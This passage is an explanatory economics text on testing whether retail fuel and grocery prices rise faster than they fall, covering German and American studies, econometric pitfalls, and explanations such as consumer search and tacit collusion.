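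An auditor who compared pump prices with crude oil, the most widely published cost, would have missed most of this asymmetry. In Chesnes's data, the asymmetry between crude oil and pump prices was weak, and in many areas the initial asymmetry was in the opposite direction. A longer record also made asymmetry easier to detect. With all eight years of data, Chesnes could reject symmetry between the branded rack price and the pump price in nearly every area, but with 2009 alone he could do so in fewer than two-thirds.

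### Did a German price portal reverse the pattern?

Germany has richer data than the United States because its fuel stations must report every price change. In 2011 the Federal Cartel Office concluded that five brands dominated the market, and the government responded by creating a transparency unit. Since December 2013 the unit has received price changes in real time and passed them to websites and apps where drivers can compare stations. The government hoped this would make stations compete harder and cut prices sooner.

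Frondel, Horvath and colleagues (2019), in *Increased Market Transparency in Germany's Gasoline Market*, compared the 23 months before the portal opened with the 23 months from January 2014. They followed the same 5,650 stations throughout, fitted a separate error correction model to each, and averaged the results. They used the wholesale price of petrol at Rotterdam as their cost measure.

Before the portal, a €1 rise in the wholesale price added €0.98 to the pump price by the second day, more than the long-run effect of €0.79, while a €1 fall took off only €0.68. After the portal, pump prices responded faster to falls than to rises. By the third day, a €1 rise had added €0.65 and a €1 fall had taken off €0.83. Rises took about 24 days to reach their full effect, while falls took about a week.

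Based on the area between the response curves, someone who bought six litres a day before the portal lost about 5.8 cents each time the wholesale price rose by 1 cent and fell back. After the portal, the same buyer gained about 7 cents. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Rockets and Feathers in the German Gasoline Market: An Obituary*.

In *Rockets and Feathers Revisited: Asymmetric Retail Gasoline Pricing in the Era of Market Transparency*, Asane-Otoo and Dannemann (2022) disputed that the pattern had disappeared. They fitted one model to 21.8 million daily prices from 12,804 stations between 2014 and 2018, all after the portal opened, using the price of Brent crude oil as the cost. Half the gap between the pump price and its long-run level closed in about six days when the price was below that level, but took about twelve when it was above. They found the same pattern in cities,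 in the countryside and at every major brand, and called rockets and feathers the norm.

Asane-Otoo and Dannemann later changed both the cost measure and the model. *Station Heterogeneity and Asymmetric Gasoline Price Responses* (2022) estimated each station's wholesale cost from eight regional markets and the driving distance to its supply depot, and fitted a separate model to each of 12,613 stations. Of these, 6,718 showed rockets and feathers, 4,474 showed the reverse, and 1,421 were symmetric.

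| | Frondel and colleagues | Asane-Otoo and Dannemann, first study | Asane-Otoo and Dannemann, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations | 5,650 | 12,804 | 12,613 |
| Period after the portal | January 2014 to November 2015 | 2014 to 2018 | 2014 to 2018 |
| Petrol | E10 (up to 10% ethanol) | E5 (up to 5% ethanol) | E5 |
| Cost | Wholesale petrol, Rotterdam | Brent crude oil | Regional wholesale petrol |
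| Model | One per station, then averaged | One for all stations | One per station |
| Basis of the verdict | Whole path of the price response | Speed at which gaps close | Speed at which gaps close |
| Result after the portal | Prices fall faster | Prices rise faster | Prices rise faster at 53% of stations |

The follow-up partly explains the gap. With crude oil as the cost and one model for all stations, Asane-Otoo and Dannemann estimated that prices corrected 5.6% of a deviation each day when they were too low and 2.1% when they were too high. With wholesale petrol as the cost, the figures were 4.2% and 2.4%. The asymmetry was smaller but remained, and they concluded that crude oil seems to overstate it. In Chesnes's American results, crude oil instead hid an asymmetry that the rack price revealed. A poor cost measure can therefore err in the seller's favour or against it, and an auditor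 can't assume which.

Using one model for every station also made the German result look more like rockets and feathers. The authors sorted the stations by their individual results and then fitted a single model to each group. The stations that had looked symmetric individually now appeared to raise prices faster than they cut them, closing 4.0% of the gap each day when the price was too low and 2.8% when it was too high. The stations that had shown the reverse pattern now looked symmetric. Frondel and colleagues also tried a single model and got results close to their station averages, so this may not happen in every dataset.

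The two teams also measured asymmetry differently. Asane-Otoo and Dannemann compared how fast high and low prices return to their long-run level, while Frondel and colleagues traced the whole response, including the first days. In Frondel and colleagues' estimates, prices that were too high returned slightly faster than prices that were too low, both before the portal (coefficients of 0.56 and 0.50) and after it (0.22 and 0.20). From those speeds alone, they would not have reported rockets and feathers in either period. Their result came from the immediate responses. Before the portal, 56% of a cost rise and 43% of a fall reached the pump at once, compared with 32% and 43% afterwards.

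Asane-Otoo and Dannemann's first article also rejects symmetry in the short-run responses, but it does not print the coefficients, so readers cannot tell which direction was faster in the first few days or calculate how much a driver lost. Part of the dispute may therefore be about two different quantities, but not all of it can be, because the two teams' estimates of the gap-closing speeds also point in opposite directions.

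Two other explanations, the control variables and the mix of brands, look weak. Asane-Otoo and Dannemann allowed for weather, holidays, the day of the week and neighbouring stations' prices, and Frondel and colleagues did not. But leaving these variables out hardly changed the speeds in Asane-Otoo and Dannemann's 2022 article. Frondel and colleagues dropped 3,760 stations with patchy early data, many of them small independents, so major brands made up about 60% of their sample. Yet they found nearly identical patterns at Aral, Shell and unbranded stations, and Asane-Otoo and Dannemann also found rockets and feathers across brands.

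The difference in period is harder to dismiss. Frondel and colleagues' data end in November 2015, less than two years after the portal opened. Asane-Otoo and Dannemann point out that sellers can also use the portal to watch one another, which makes it easier to keep prices up without an explicit agreement. If sellers took a few years to learn this, the asymmetry could have disappeared in 2014 and come back later. Separate estimates for 2014–2015 and 2016–2018, with the same cost measure and model, would test this directly, but the 2022 article does not include them.

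The claim that the portal caused a reversal has weaknesses, and Frondel and colleagues did not make it outright. They had no comparison group of stations outside the scheme. Their theory, in which a portal makes more drivers shop around, predicted faster price cuts and no change in price rises, but in the data price rises slowed sharply. The prices from before the portal also came from a different source, drivers who posted them through an app. Where the two sources overlapped, in the autumn of 2013, their average prices had a correlation of 99.7%. This suggests that the app's price levels were reliable, but some reports could still have arrived a day late, which matters because the dispute is about the first week.

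In *The Impact of the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels on Gasoline Prices in Germany*, Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth (2017) compared Germany with other European countries and found that petrol and diesel prices rose after the portal opened. So even if price cuts came faster, drivers may not have paid less overall.

Rockets and feathers pricing appears to have persisted at about half of German stations after the portal was introduced. *Station heterogeneity and asymmetric gasoline price responses* (Asane-Otoo and Dannemann, 2021), a version of the follow-up study, found it at 52% of stations. Another version with the same title, which covered 13,756 stations and used data to the end of 2020, found it at 53%. These results are unlikely to be due to chance alone, because if all 12,613 stations in the 2021 version priced symmetrically, tests at the usual 5% level would produce only about 630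 false alarms. Those false alarms could cluster, however, since stations share the same cost shocks. A national average is weak evidence about any particular station, so an auditor who wants to accuse one needs to test that station's own prices.

### Why groceries are harder

The broadest evidence beyond fuel is Sam Peltzman's *Prices Rise Faster than They Fall* (2000), which tested 77 consumer goods and 165 producer goods in the United States. It found asymmetry in more than two-thirds of these markets, about equally often for producer and consumer goods. On average, prices immediately responded at least twice as much to a cost increase as to a decrease, and the difference lasted at least five to eight months. A delay that long in grocery prices would matter much more to a family than a ten-day delay at the petrol pump.

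Peltzman also compared a single supermarket chain's prices with its own costs and found no asymmetry, which is evidence against blaming the shop. The asymmetry was larger than average where goods passed through a fragmented wholesale system, so a shop could pass on rises and falls in its own costs in the same way while its customers still waited months for a fall in farm prices to reach them.

Studies of particular foods also show the need to separate the stages of the supply chain. In *Price Transmission and Asymmetric Adjustment in the U.S. Beef Sector* (1999), Barry Goodwin and Matthew Holt used threshold models to follow weekly beef prices from farm to wholesaler to shop. Price shocks travelled mostly in that direction, with little feedback from shops to farms, and the responses to increases and decreases differed only modestly. In *Asymmetric Cost Pass-Through?* (2016), Jens-Peter Loy,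 Christoph Weiss and Thomas Glauben used supermarket scanner data on individual milk products and stores in Germany. They examined whether asymmetry varied with market power, the effort shoppers must make to compare prices, and the shop's cost of changing a price.

In *Asymmetric Price Adjustment in the Small* (2008), Haipeng Chen, Daniel Levy, Sourav Ray and Mark Bergen used a simpler measure, the size of each price change. In weekly scanner data from a large American supermarket chain, price increases outnumbered decreases for changes of up to about 10 cents. Inflation explained only part of this, because the pattern remained when they excluded inflationary periods, and even for products whose prices had not risen over time.

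An auditor can run this test without cost data, but it doesn't measure a buyer's loss. Suppose a shop raises the price of a jar of coffee by 5 cents six times and then cuts it by 30 cents. The record shows six small increases and no small decreases, yet the price is back where it started. Whether shoppers lost money depends on how long each price lasted and what the coffee cost the shop. The test is better suited to finding products that deserve a closer look.

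Estimating how prices respond to costs is much harder for groceries than for petrol, partly because of promotions. A yoghurt that normally costs £2 might drop to £1.50 for two weeks and then return to £2. If the shop's cost happened to rise in the week the promotion ended, a regression would count the 50p increase as a very fast response. Analysts can remove promotions and study only the regular price, but shops may pass on cost cuts through deeper or more frequent promotions. An auditor who removes them could wrongly accuse a shop of keeping savings that it had passed on to customers.

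Store brands create another difficulty. A supermarket's contract for its own-brand milk may follow the price of raw milk, while a manufacturer of branded yoghurt may barely change its wholesale price. If the retail prices of the two products respond differently to the farm price, the cause may be what the shop pays its suppliers.

Most foods also have several important inputs. If raw milk makes up 40% of the cost of a carton, a 10% fall in its price lowers the total cost by only 4%, and a 7% rise in everything else would cancel the saving. A test that includes only raw milk would show a cost cut that was not passed on to shoppers. The problem is much smaller for petrol because crude oil is the dominant input.

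Even the shop's own records may not contain the cost an auditor needs. Suppliers pay rebates and contribute to promotions, which may not appear in any one product's invoice price. The scanner data from Dominick's, the Chicago chain whose records economists have used most, give the average cost of the stock on hand. After a wholesale price cut, that average falls slowly as the shop sells its old stock, so a late cut in the retail price may look prompt when compared with the recorded cost. Peltzman's finding that the chain responded evenly to rises and falls in its costs is therefore weaker evidence of how it responded to the current wholesale price.

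Official inquiries can obtain more of these records, but they tend to examine the level of margins rather than how prices respond to cost cuts. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's *Supermarkets Inquiry* (2025) found that higher costs accounted for most of the increase in grocery prices over the previous five financial years. It also found that the supermarket chains Aldi, Coles and Woolworths had increased their margins, so part of the price increase became extra profit. Higher margins don't show how the chains respond when costs fall, but they can be mistaken for asymmetry if the data cover only a period of rising costs.

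### How often do studies find asymmetry?

Reviews agree that asymmetry is common, but they give no single rate that an auditor could treat as normal. In *Econometric Models of Asymmetric Price Transmission* (2007), Giliola Frey and Matteo Manera surveyed studies of many commodities and concluded that asymmetry is likely in a wide range of markets and models. Jochen Meyer and Stephan von Cramon-Taubadel's *Asymmetric Price Transmission* (2004) concentrated on agricultural markets and found that nearly half of the tests it reviewed rejected symmetry. For petrol, Frondel and colleagues report that the literature supports rockets and feathers more often than not, but that results vary widely between places and periods.

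Jordi Perdiguero-García tried to explain that variation in *Symmetric or Asymmetric Oil Prices?* (2013), a meta-analysis that treats each earlier result as one observation and looks for the features that predict it. He found that results depended on the stage of the industry, the type of data, the years covered, the control variables and the type of publication. The American studies fit the finding about stage well. Bachmeier and Griffin disagree with Borenstein and colleagues mostly about one early stage of the chain, and Chesnes found a strong effect at another stage. Perdiguero-García also concluded that more competition makes asymmetry less likely.

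For food, Zoltán Bakucs, Jan Fałkowski and Imre Fertő similarly compared studies in *Does Market Structure Influence Price Transmission in the Agro-Food Sector?* (2014). They found that asymmetry between farm and shop prices was more likely where farms were fragmented, governments gave farmers more support, and retail price controls were stricter. These are correlations across studies of different products and countries, so they can suggest where to look but can't establish why a particular supermarket's prices fall slowly.

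The reviews are less helpful on publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals are more willing to publish a rejection of symmetry than a null result. Counting published rejections cannot correct for unpublished studies. Perdiguero-García compares publication types, and a gap between journal articles and working papers could be a sign of this bias, but it could also reflect differences in data or method. A more direct test checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, as they would if small studies were published only when their results were striking. That is difficult here because studies report asymmetry in different units, such as F statistics, half-lives and cents per gallon, and many reviews record each result only as a yes or no.

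Studies that test many markets and report every result are less prone to this bias. Peltzman's two-thirds figure comes from 242 goods, including those where he found no effect, and the German follow-up reports stations that cut prices faster than they raised them, as well as stations that did the opposite. Both studies show that an unusually slow price cut is weak evidence against a particular seller, because so many sellers in ordinary markets would fail the same test.

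## When do the data create or hide an asymmetry?

Faults in an auditor's data or method can make a seller who treats cost rises and cost falls alike fail a test for asymmetry, and the same faults can hide a real asymmetry. Some push the result in a predictable direction and others can push it either way, so an auditor should check for each before accusing anyone.

### Comparing the price with the wrong week's cost

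Suppose a seller charges cost plus 10p but changes its price two weeks after the cost changes. When the cost rises from 100p to 110p, the price stays at 110p for two weeks, so the spread drops from 10p to zero. The price then rises to 120p. When the cost later falls back to 100p, the price stays at 120p for two weeks, so the spread rises from 10p to 20p. The delay is the same in both directions, but an auditor who looks only at the fall would mistake it for exploitation.

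An auditor can correct for this by subtracting the cost from two weeks earlier, as the CMA does with its fuel benchmark. This seller's corrected spread is then 10p every week. But the right lag differs between sellers, and too long a lag reverses the error. If the auditor subtracts the cost from four weeks earlier, the spread looks 10p too high for two weeks after each price rise and 10p too low for two weeks after each price cut.

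If the seller's delay is the same in both directions, these errors cancel over a full rise and fall. An auditor can therefore judge the seller over a period in which the cost ends near where it started, and repeat the calculation with several lags. An accusation that holds with a two-week lag but not with a three-week lag is unreliable.

A regression can estimate the delay instead of assuming it, but only up to the longest lag it includes. Deltas and Polemis (2018), in *Estimating Retail Gasoline Price Dynamics*, ran many versions of the usual models on 20 years of petrol prices from 28 European Union countries. Their estimates of pass-through after one and two months were generally higher when the model included more lags. If cost cuts take longer than cost rises to reach the pump, a model with too few lags can make delayed cuts look as if they were never passed on.

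### Leaving out cost decreases

An auditor who suspects that a seller overreacts to cost increases may study only the increases and record every decrease as zero. Economists studying how oil prices affect the US economy did this for years. Kilian and Vigfusson (2011), in *Are the responses of the U.S. economy asymmetric in energy price increases*, showed that this method exaggerates the response even when increases and decreases have equal effects.

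Suppose a seller immediately passes on half of every cost change, up or down, and that weekly cost changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1p. A regression of the price change on cost increases alone will give about 0.73 instead of 0.5. The slope in such a regression is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the explanatory one:

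- The covariance is 0.25, because the true response is 0.5 and increases supply half of the variance in cost.
- The recorded increase averages 0.399p when decreases count as zero, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
- The slope is 0.25 ÷ 0.341 = 0.73.

On a chart, every week in which the cost fell sits at zero on the cost axis, although the price fell in those weeks too. These points pull down the left end of the fitted line, making the line steeper. A larger sample doesn't reduce this error.

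The size of the error depends on how often costs rise. Kilian and Vigfusson, in *Pitfalls in Estimating Asymmetric Effects of Energy Price Shocks*, found by simulation that the method multiplies the true response by 2.70 when 10% of cost changes are increases, but by only 1.08 when 90% are. The same multipliers apply in mirror image to a regression on decreases alone. For the seller who always passes on half, they give these estimates:

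| Share of cost changes that are increases | Estimate from increases alone | Estimate from decreases alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 1.35 |

If costs mostly fall during the period, an auditor who runs separate regressions for cost increases and decreases will find a rockets-and-feathers pattern even when the seller responds to both in the same way. If costs mostly rise, the same method can hide a real asymmetry. Putting increases and decreases in the same regression, as Borenstein and colleagues did, avoids both errors.

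In research on oil and the economy, the usual method implied that an unexpected 15% rise in the oil price cut US output by 1.1% within two years, while an equal fall had no effect. When Kilian and Vigfusson included both price increases and decreases and corrected how economists computed the responses, they estimated that output fell by 0.47% after a rise and grew by 0.39% after a fall.

### Similar coefficients, different responses

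If every coefficient in the model is the same for rises and falls, the price paths after a rise and a fall are mirror images. A test can fail to find a difference between the coefficients, but it can't establish that they are equal, and a small difference can matter if prices return slowly to their long-run level. Suppose the first-week response is 0.45 for a rise and 0.40 for a fall, and 5% of any gap closes each week. A test on noisy data may not detect that difference. Yet each time the cost rises by 10p and falls back, the price is left 0.5p a litre too high, and this excess shrinks by only 5% a week, so someone who buys a litre a week loses 0.5p ÷ 0.05 = 10p in total.

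The opposite mistake is also possible. In one of their models, Kilian and Vigfusson let oil prices have an extra effect when they exceeded their highest level of the previous three years. Tests on the coefficients rejected symmetry for US output and petrol consumption, but the estimated responses to a typical rise and a typical fall in the oil price were almost identical. For unemployment, the test did not reject symmetry, yet the responses to large shocks looked the least symmetric, though chance could explain the difference.

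Kilian and Vigfusson therefore recommend testing the responses directly. The analyst simulates many possible futures with and without a sudden cost rise, averages the difference in price, and does the same for an equal fall. If the seller responds symmetrically, the two average responses add up to zero in every week. The simulation must include later cost changes, because a rise may often be followed by a partial fall, and the price will respond to both. The result can depend on the size of the shock, so an auditor should try a typical cost change as well as a large one.

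### Averaging over time and over sellers

Weekly and monthly data lose the order of events within each period. Suppose a seller always passes on cost changes three days later, and an auditor records the price and the cost every Monday. If the cost rises on a Tuesday, the price has also risen by the next Monday, so the response appears immediate. If the cost falls on a Saturday, the price has not changed by Monday, so the response appears to take a week.

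Such accidents tend to even out when there are many rises and falls spread over the week. They may not in a short record, or in a market where costs tend to change on particular days. Averaging can also hide an asymmetry that lasts only a few days. The difference that Chesnes found at American pumps faded within about ten days, so a monthly average would blur most of it. An auditor with daily data can run the test on daily, weekly and monthly versions and see whether the answer changes.

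Averages over sellers can hide opposite patterns. If one station's customers lose 16p whenever the cost rises by 10p and falls back, and another station's customers gain 16p, the average shows no loss. Germany has thousands of stations of each kind, according to the station-by-station estimates. An auditor can see both groups by fitting a model to each seller before averaging the results.

### Prices that stay fixed for days

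Daily data for individual sellers avoid these problems but create a new one, because many sellers don't change their prices every day. Kim's *Revisiting Rockets and Feathers* covers 709 petrol stations in Seoul from 2009 to 2019. Wholesale costs changed almost daily, but stations typically waited a week between price changes. About 10% of daily observations showed a change in the pump price, compared with about 67% of weekly ones.

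The standard model assumes that each cost change moves the price by some fraction. On most days in Seoul, the price did not move at all, and then a single jump covered several days of cost changes. Statisticians call such responses censored, because the data show zero on days when the seller's preferred price had changed but its posted price had not. Kim ran the same kind of error correction model on four versions of the data and got different answers:

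| Data | 2009–2014 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, city average | Prices rise faster | Prices rise faster |
| Weekly, by station | Prices rise faster | Prices rise faster |
| Daily, city average | Prices rise somewhat faster for three weeks | Prices rise faster for three weeks, then the response to cost cuts overtakes |
| Daily, by station | Almost no difference | Stronger response to cost cuts, especially after two weeks |

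Kim attributes the unstable daily results to censoring and considers the weekly data more reliable because they contain fewer zeros. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because a method can give the same wrong answer in both periods and Kim did not test the models on artificial data with a known answer. The safer conclusion is that more frequent data do not automatically give a better test.

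Infrequent price changes can also produce a lopsided outcome even if the seller's rule is neutral. Suppose a seller changes its price only when the cost has moved by 6p, in either direction, since the last change. If the cost rises by 2p a day, the price goes up on the third day. If the cost then falls by 0.5p a day, the price comes down on the twelfth. Someone who buys a litre a day saves 6p during the rise and overpays by 33p during the fall. The net loss of 27p results from a neutral rule, so it is not one-directional exploitation.

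This probably explains little in Seoul, where the average daily rise in wholesale cost was about as large as the average fall. Elsewhere, an auditor can check by applying a neutral 6p rule to the real cost record and comparing the buyer's loss under that rule with the actual loss. An auditor can also model the timing and size of the seller's price changes separately.

### Structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in the relationship between price and cost. Suppose a station charges its fuel cost plus 10p and reprices every day. Over one year, the fuel cost rises by 20p and so does the price. Rent then goes up, so the station starts charging its fuel cost plus 14p. Over the next year, the fuel cost falls by 20p, but the price ends only 16p lower. An auditor who doesn't know about the rent will calculate a pass-through of 100% for the rise and 80% for the fall, although the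 station passed on every change in its fuel cost in full.

A lasting increase in any cost the model omits can produce this kind of false alarm, and a lasting decrease can hide a real asymmetry. In *La robustesse des tests de transmission asymétrique des prix*, Meyer and Von Cramon-Taubadel (2004) simulated symmetric price data with structural breaks. They found that tests that should have rejected symmetry in 5% of runs rejected it in considerably more, and they advise analysts to test for breaks before testing for asymmetry.

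Breaks are common enough in real fuel data to matter. Kim found one in Seoul in the first week of 2015, soon after oil prices collapsed, and Malkidis and Fountas (2020) found one in October 2014 in a study of petrol and diesel. Both studies split their data at the break. In Seoul, the gap between full-service and self-service prices for regular petrol more than tripled from the first period to the second, so a single long-run relationship would have been hard to defend.

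Splitting the data at the break leaves fewer observations on each side, and one side may contain mostly cost rises or mostly cost falls. An auditor can instead keep the data together and let the long-run markup change at the break. However, the break may itself be evidence. If it falls in the week when a seller installed new pricing software, the auditor should compare the seller's responses before and after that date, because a model that only adjusts for the change could hide the harm.

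### The wrong cost or the wrong price

Comparing pump prices with crude oil prices overstated the asymmetry at German stations and hid much of it at American ones. One reason is that such a comparison covers every stage from the oil market to the pump. For 2014 to 2018, Malkidis and Fountas found asymmetry at the refining stage for both petrol and diesel. An auditor who compared pump prices only with crude oil prices could blame a retailer for a delay that began at the refinery.

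The choice of benchmark does not always matter. Deltas and Polemis used both crude oil and wholesale petrol and found little difference in the estimates. But they measured pass-through after one and two months, by which time a difference of a few days would have largely disappeared. For an auditor interested in the first week, the price at the stage just before the seller is still the better benchmark.

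Taxes can cause similar errors. In November 2018, South Korea temporarily cut its fuel tax by about 111 won a litre, roughly 15 times the average daily change in wholesale cost. Stations usually respond quickly to tax changes. A model that leaves out the tax would attribute the resulting price cut to changes in wholesale costs that month, so Kim included separate terms for tax rises and tax cuts.

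The recorded price can be as misleading as the cost. *Temporary Sales Prices and Asymmetric Price Transmission* (Tifaoui and von Cramon-Taubadel, 2017) uses German scanner data on butter to compare shops' actual prices with their regular prices, which exclude temporary sales. Including the sales made price responses look faster and more asymmetric. Because shops may pass on cost cuts through promotions, an auditor should report results with and without temporary sales.

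### Low power and repeated attempts

Threshold tests, like the others, often miss a real asymmetry when the record is short. Schild and Schweikert (2019), in *On the Validity of Tests for Asymmetry in Residual-Based Threshold Cointegration Models*, simulated markets in which 75% of a gap closed each period on one side of the long-run price and only 50% on the other. A properly calibrated threshold test detected the difference in 14% of runs with 100 observations, 25% with 200 and 50% with 400. When the speeds were 75% and 25%, it detected the difference in 34%, 64% and 93% of runs. A seller with a large asymmetry could therefore be more likely than not to pass a test based on two years of weekly prices (about 100 observations).

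Running many tests can make a symmetric seller look asymmetric. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on such a seller, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests that fit different models to the same data are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but an auditor who reports only the most striking result will still accuse too many sellers.

Deltas and Polemis found that the spread of their estimates across models and datasets was two to three times as wide as the confidence intervals that studies usually report for a single model. Across all runs, pass-through was generally symmetric. The rockets-and-feathers pattern, in which prices rise faster than they fall, appeared mainly when they used monthly pre-tax prices, measured them in currency units rather than logarithms, and left out the error correction term. Each of these choices can look reasonable on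 its own, which leaves room to search for a particular result. An auditor should therefore choose the main test before seeing the results and then report how the answer changes under the alternatives.

Some searches are part of the test itself, such as the search for the best-fitting threshold. Many analysts also test for asymmetry only after finding that price and cost are cointegrated. Schild and Schweikert show that this first step can raise the false-alarm rate. If the cointegration test detects a real relationship 80% of the time, the asymmetry test's nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 5% ÷ 0.8 = 6.25%.

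### Testing the test on a symmetric seller

An auditor can measure the combined effect of many of these faults by running the whole procedure on artificial data from a seller who is symmetric by construction:

1. Take the real cost record, or generate costs that behave like it.
2. Create prices with a rule that treats rises and falls alike, such as a two-week delay or a 6p trigger, and add random variation similar to that in the real prices.
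3. Average the data, remove promotions and fill gaps exactly as in the real audit.
4. Run the chosen test, including any search for lags, breaks or thresholds.
5. Repeat the last three steps at least 1,000 times, with fresh random variation each time, and count how often the test reports an asymmetry.

A sound test at the 5% level should give about 50 false alarms in 1,000 simulated runs, and chance will usually keep the count between 36 and 64. If there are 250, the auditor can't rely on the usual 5% cut-off. One solution is to accuse the seller only if the test statistic from its real data is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

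Schild and Schweikert ran this kind of check on the Enders–Siklos test, using artificial prices that returned to their long-run level at the same speed from above and below. In the momentum version, which depends on whether the gap from that level has just grown or shrunk, they searched for the best threshold after excluding the most extreme 15% of values at each end. The test falsely indicated an asymmetry in 23% of runs with 100 observations and 28% of runs with 400. Across all their sample sizes and exclusion rules, the false-alarm rate ranged from 16% to 40% and usually rose with sample size. It fell to about 5% when they replaced the standard cut-off with one from a bootstrap that assumed symmetry.

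The correction also mattered for real fuel prices. In weekly data from 2010 to 2017, the standard momentum test with a searched threshold found asymmetry in Canada, France, Italy and Great Britain, but only the British result remained significant at the 5% level after the bootstrap correction. The British estimates favoured drivers, because prices returned to their long-run level faster when the margin had just widened than when it had just narrowed.

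The auditor should then repeat the simulation with a seller who exploits buyers, for example one whose customers lose 16p every time the cost rises by 10p and falls back. If the test catches that seller in only 30% of runs, passing it is weak evidence that a real seller isn't exploiting buyers. The simulation covers only the faults the auditor builds into it, so an unknown rent increase or an inaccurate cost benchmark can still lead to a false accusation.

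## If the asymmetry is real, what else could explain it?

When petrol prices do rise faster than they fall, the best-supported explanation is that few drivers compare prices after costs fall, so stations gain little by lowering theirs quickly. In some cities, recurring price wars produce much of the pattern. Economists have also suggested tacit collusion, weak local competition, fear of running out of stock and the cost of changing prices. Only some of these explanations imply that sellers are exploiting buyers.

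### Collusion around the old price

Tacit collusion means keeping prices high without an explicit agreement, and Borenstein and colleagues suggested that a fall in costs makes it easier. Suppose two neighbouring stations both charge 110p a litre when fuel costs them 100p, and the cost drops to 90p. To agree on a new price they would have to talk, which could expose them to prosecution. But each can leave its price at 110p and see whether the other does the same. The old price becomes a focal point, the choice each expects the other to make. When one station eventually cuts its price, the other follows and both prices drop quickly to about 100p. This doesn't work when costs rise, because a station that kept its old price would lose its profit.

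If local collusion explains the asymmetry, each station's price should hold steady and then drop suddenly, at different times in different neighbourhoods. The city's average price could still fall gradually as local arrangements collapsed one after another, so an auditor needs prices from individual stations. *Asymmetric Price Adjustment and Consumer Search* (Lewis, 2004) used such data and found very little variation between stations in how prices responded to costs, which counts against this explanation.

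### Buyers who do not compare prices

Lewis proposed a different explanation, a "reference price" model in which drivers don't know the wholesale cost and judge a price by what they last paid. Suppose they last paid 120p and the cost jumps to 125p. Every station now looks expensive, so drivers shop around, and competition holds the price down to 125p. When the cost falls to 105p, a station can charge 123p and still look cheap to someone who paid 125p. Drivers stop shopping around, so cutting the price further would attract hardly any extra customers. The next time they fill up, they expect to pay 123p, so the price falls to 121p, and so on.

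Unlike the collusion story, the model predicts that all stations will cut prices slowly and at the same time. It also predicts that how fast a price responds depends on the size of the margin rather than the direction of the cost change. Lewis found that prices responded more slowly to both cost rises and cost falls when margins were high. Once he controlled for the margin, rises and falls had similar effects. Prices still rose faster than they fell overall, because cost rises squeeze margins and cost falls widen them. An auditor who adds the margin to the regression could therefore find no asymmetry in the coefficients, even though buyers lose just as much money.

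Borenstein and colleagues had suggested another way search could matter. When costs are volatile, a driver who sees a high price can't tell whether only this station is expensive or every station is, so searching seems less worthwhile. That would widen margins whenever costs move sharply, up or down, which contradicts Lewis's finding that margins were low while prices were rising.

Drivers in the reference-price model are somewhat naive, but later models by Yang and Ye (2008) and Tappata (2009) produce a similar result with drivers who understand the market but can't see the wholesale cost. In both later models, prices vary more between stations when costs are low, so drivers search more when they believe costs are low. After a cost cut, they still believe costs are high and search little, so stations have little reason to lower prices. After a cost rise, they still believe costs are low,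 search a lot and soon learn that prices have gone up everywhere.

An auditor can also test a prediction of Yang and Ye's model. If fewer of a product's buyers shop around, its price should fall more slowly after a cost cut but rise just as fast after a cost increase.

### Local market power

Search costs and collusion both let a station keep its price above cost, so asymmetry might be worse where stations face less competition. According to *The Speed of Gasoline Price Response* (Lewis and Noel, 2010), Verlinda and Deltas each published evidence in 2008 that it is. But a high markup alone does not create an asymmetry. Something must also give the station more market power after costs fall than after they rise.

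Holt, Igami and Scheidegger (2022), in *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles*, describe Deltas's finding as a correlation between asymmetry and higher margins. But slow price cuts themselves raise a station's average margin, so the correlation could appear even if market power had nothing to do with the delay.

### Remer's test of the explanations

*An Empirical Investigation of the Determinants of Asymmetric Pricing* (Remer, 2012) is the most direct comparison of search and collusion as explanations. It uses a year of daily prices from more than 11,000 gas stations in New Jersey, Maryland, Virginia, Washington State and the areas around Philadelphia and Washington, DC. Five days after a change in the wholesale cost, stations had passed on 46% of a rise but only 24% of a fall. The difference lasted just over ten days.

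To test Yang and Ye's prediction, Remer compared premium petrol with regular. He argued that premium buyers search less, since they tend to have higher incomes and many pay extra for fuel that does little for their engines. Premium cost 26 cents a gallon more on average. If search matters, that gap should widen after a cost cut and stay the same after a cost rise. The gap did clearly widen after cost cuts, and it grew by at most 0.03 cents for each cent that costs rose.

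Comparing two fuels with nearly the same costs rules out many other explanations. Drivers might switch to premium when petrol gets cheaper, which could also widen the gap between the two prices, but then the gap should shrink when costs rise, and it did not. The comparison is weaker because Remer inferred how much premium buyers search and did not measure it. He also cites research showing that premium buyers are much less sensitive to price, so the result might partly reflect sellers' greater power over these customers.

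In his second test, Remer examined whether asymmetry is weaker where drivers have more to gain from shopping around. He treated the area within 1.5 miles of each station as its market. The gap between the cheapest and most expensive stations averaged 3.7 cents a gallon in the fifth of markets with the most uniform prices, and 21.9 cents in the fifth with the most varied prices. Asymmetry was greater where prices were uniform, as the search models predict. However, prices may be uniform in some places because everyone there shops around, and Remer acknowledges that he could not fully separate cause from effect.

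He then looked for signs of collusion in two ways:

- **Neighbouring pairs.** Two stations within a tenth of a mile of each other, with no other rival that close, can easily watch each other's prices. Some of these pairs charged more than the local average on at least 72% of days, and others on no more than 14%. If collusion caused the asymmetry, the expensive pairs should have shown more of it, but there was no significant difference.
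- **Brand concentration.** Collusion should be easier where there are few stations and many share a brand. Yet asymmetry was greater in the less concentrated markets, though only at the 90% confidence level.

These results weaken the case for collusion between neighbours, but both tests could miss an understanding among chains across a whole region. A station may also be expensive because its service is better. Remer concludes only that any collusion in his data did not produce the asymmetry, and he says a 2011 version of Lewis's paper gives some evidence for the collusion explanation.

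Remer's concentration result also conflicts with Verlinda's and Deltas's, and the three studies used different regions and kinds of price data. The year Remer studied was unusual too, because the price of oil fell from more than $126 a barrel to $31. His evidence favours search as the explanation for these stations in that year, but an auditor shouldn't assume the cause is the same elsewhere.

### Stock shortages and the cost of changing prices

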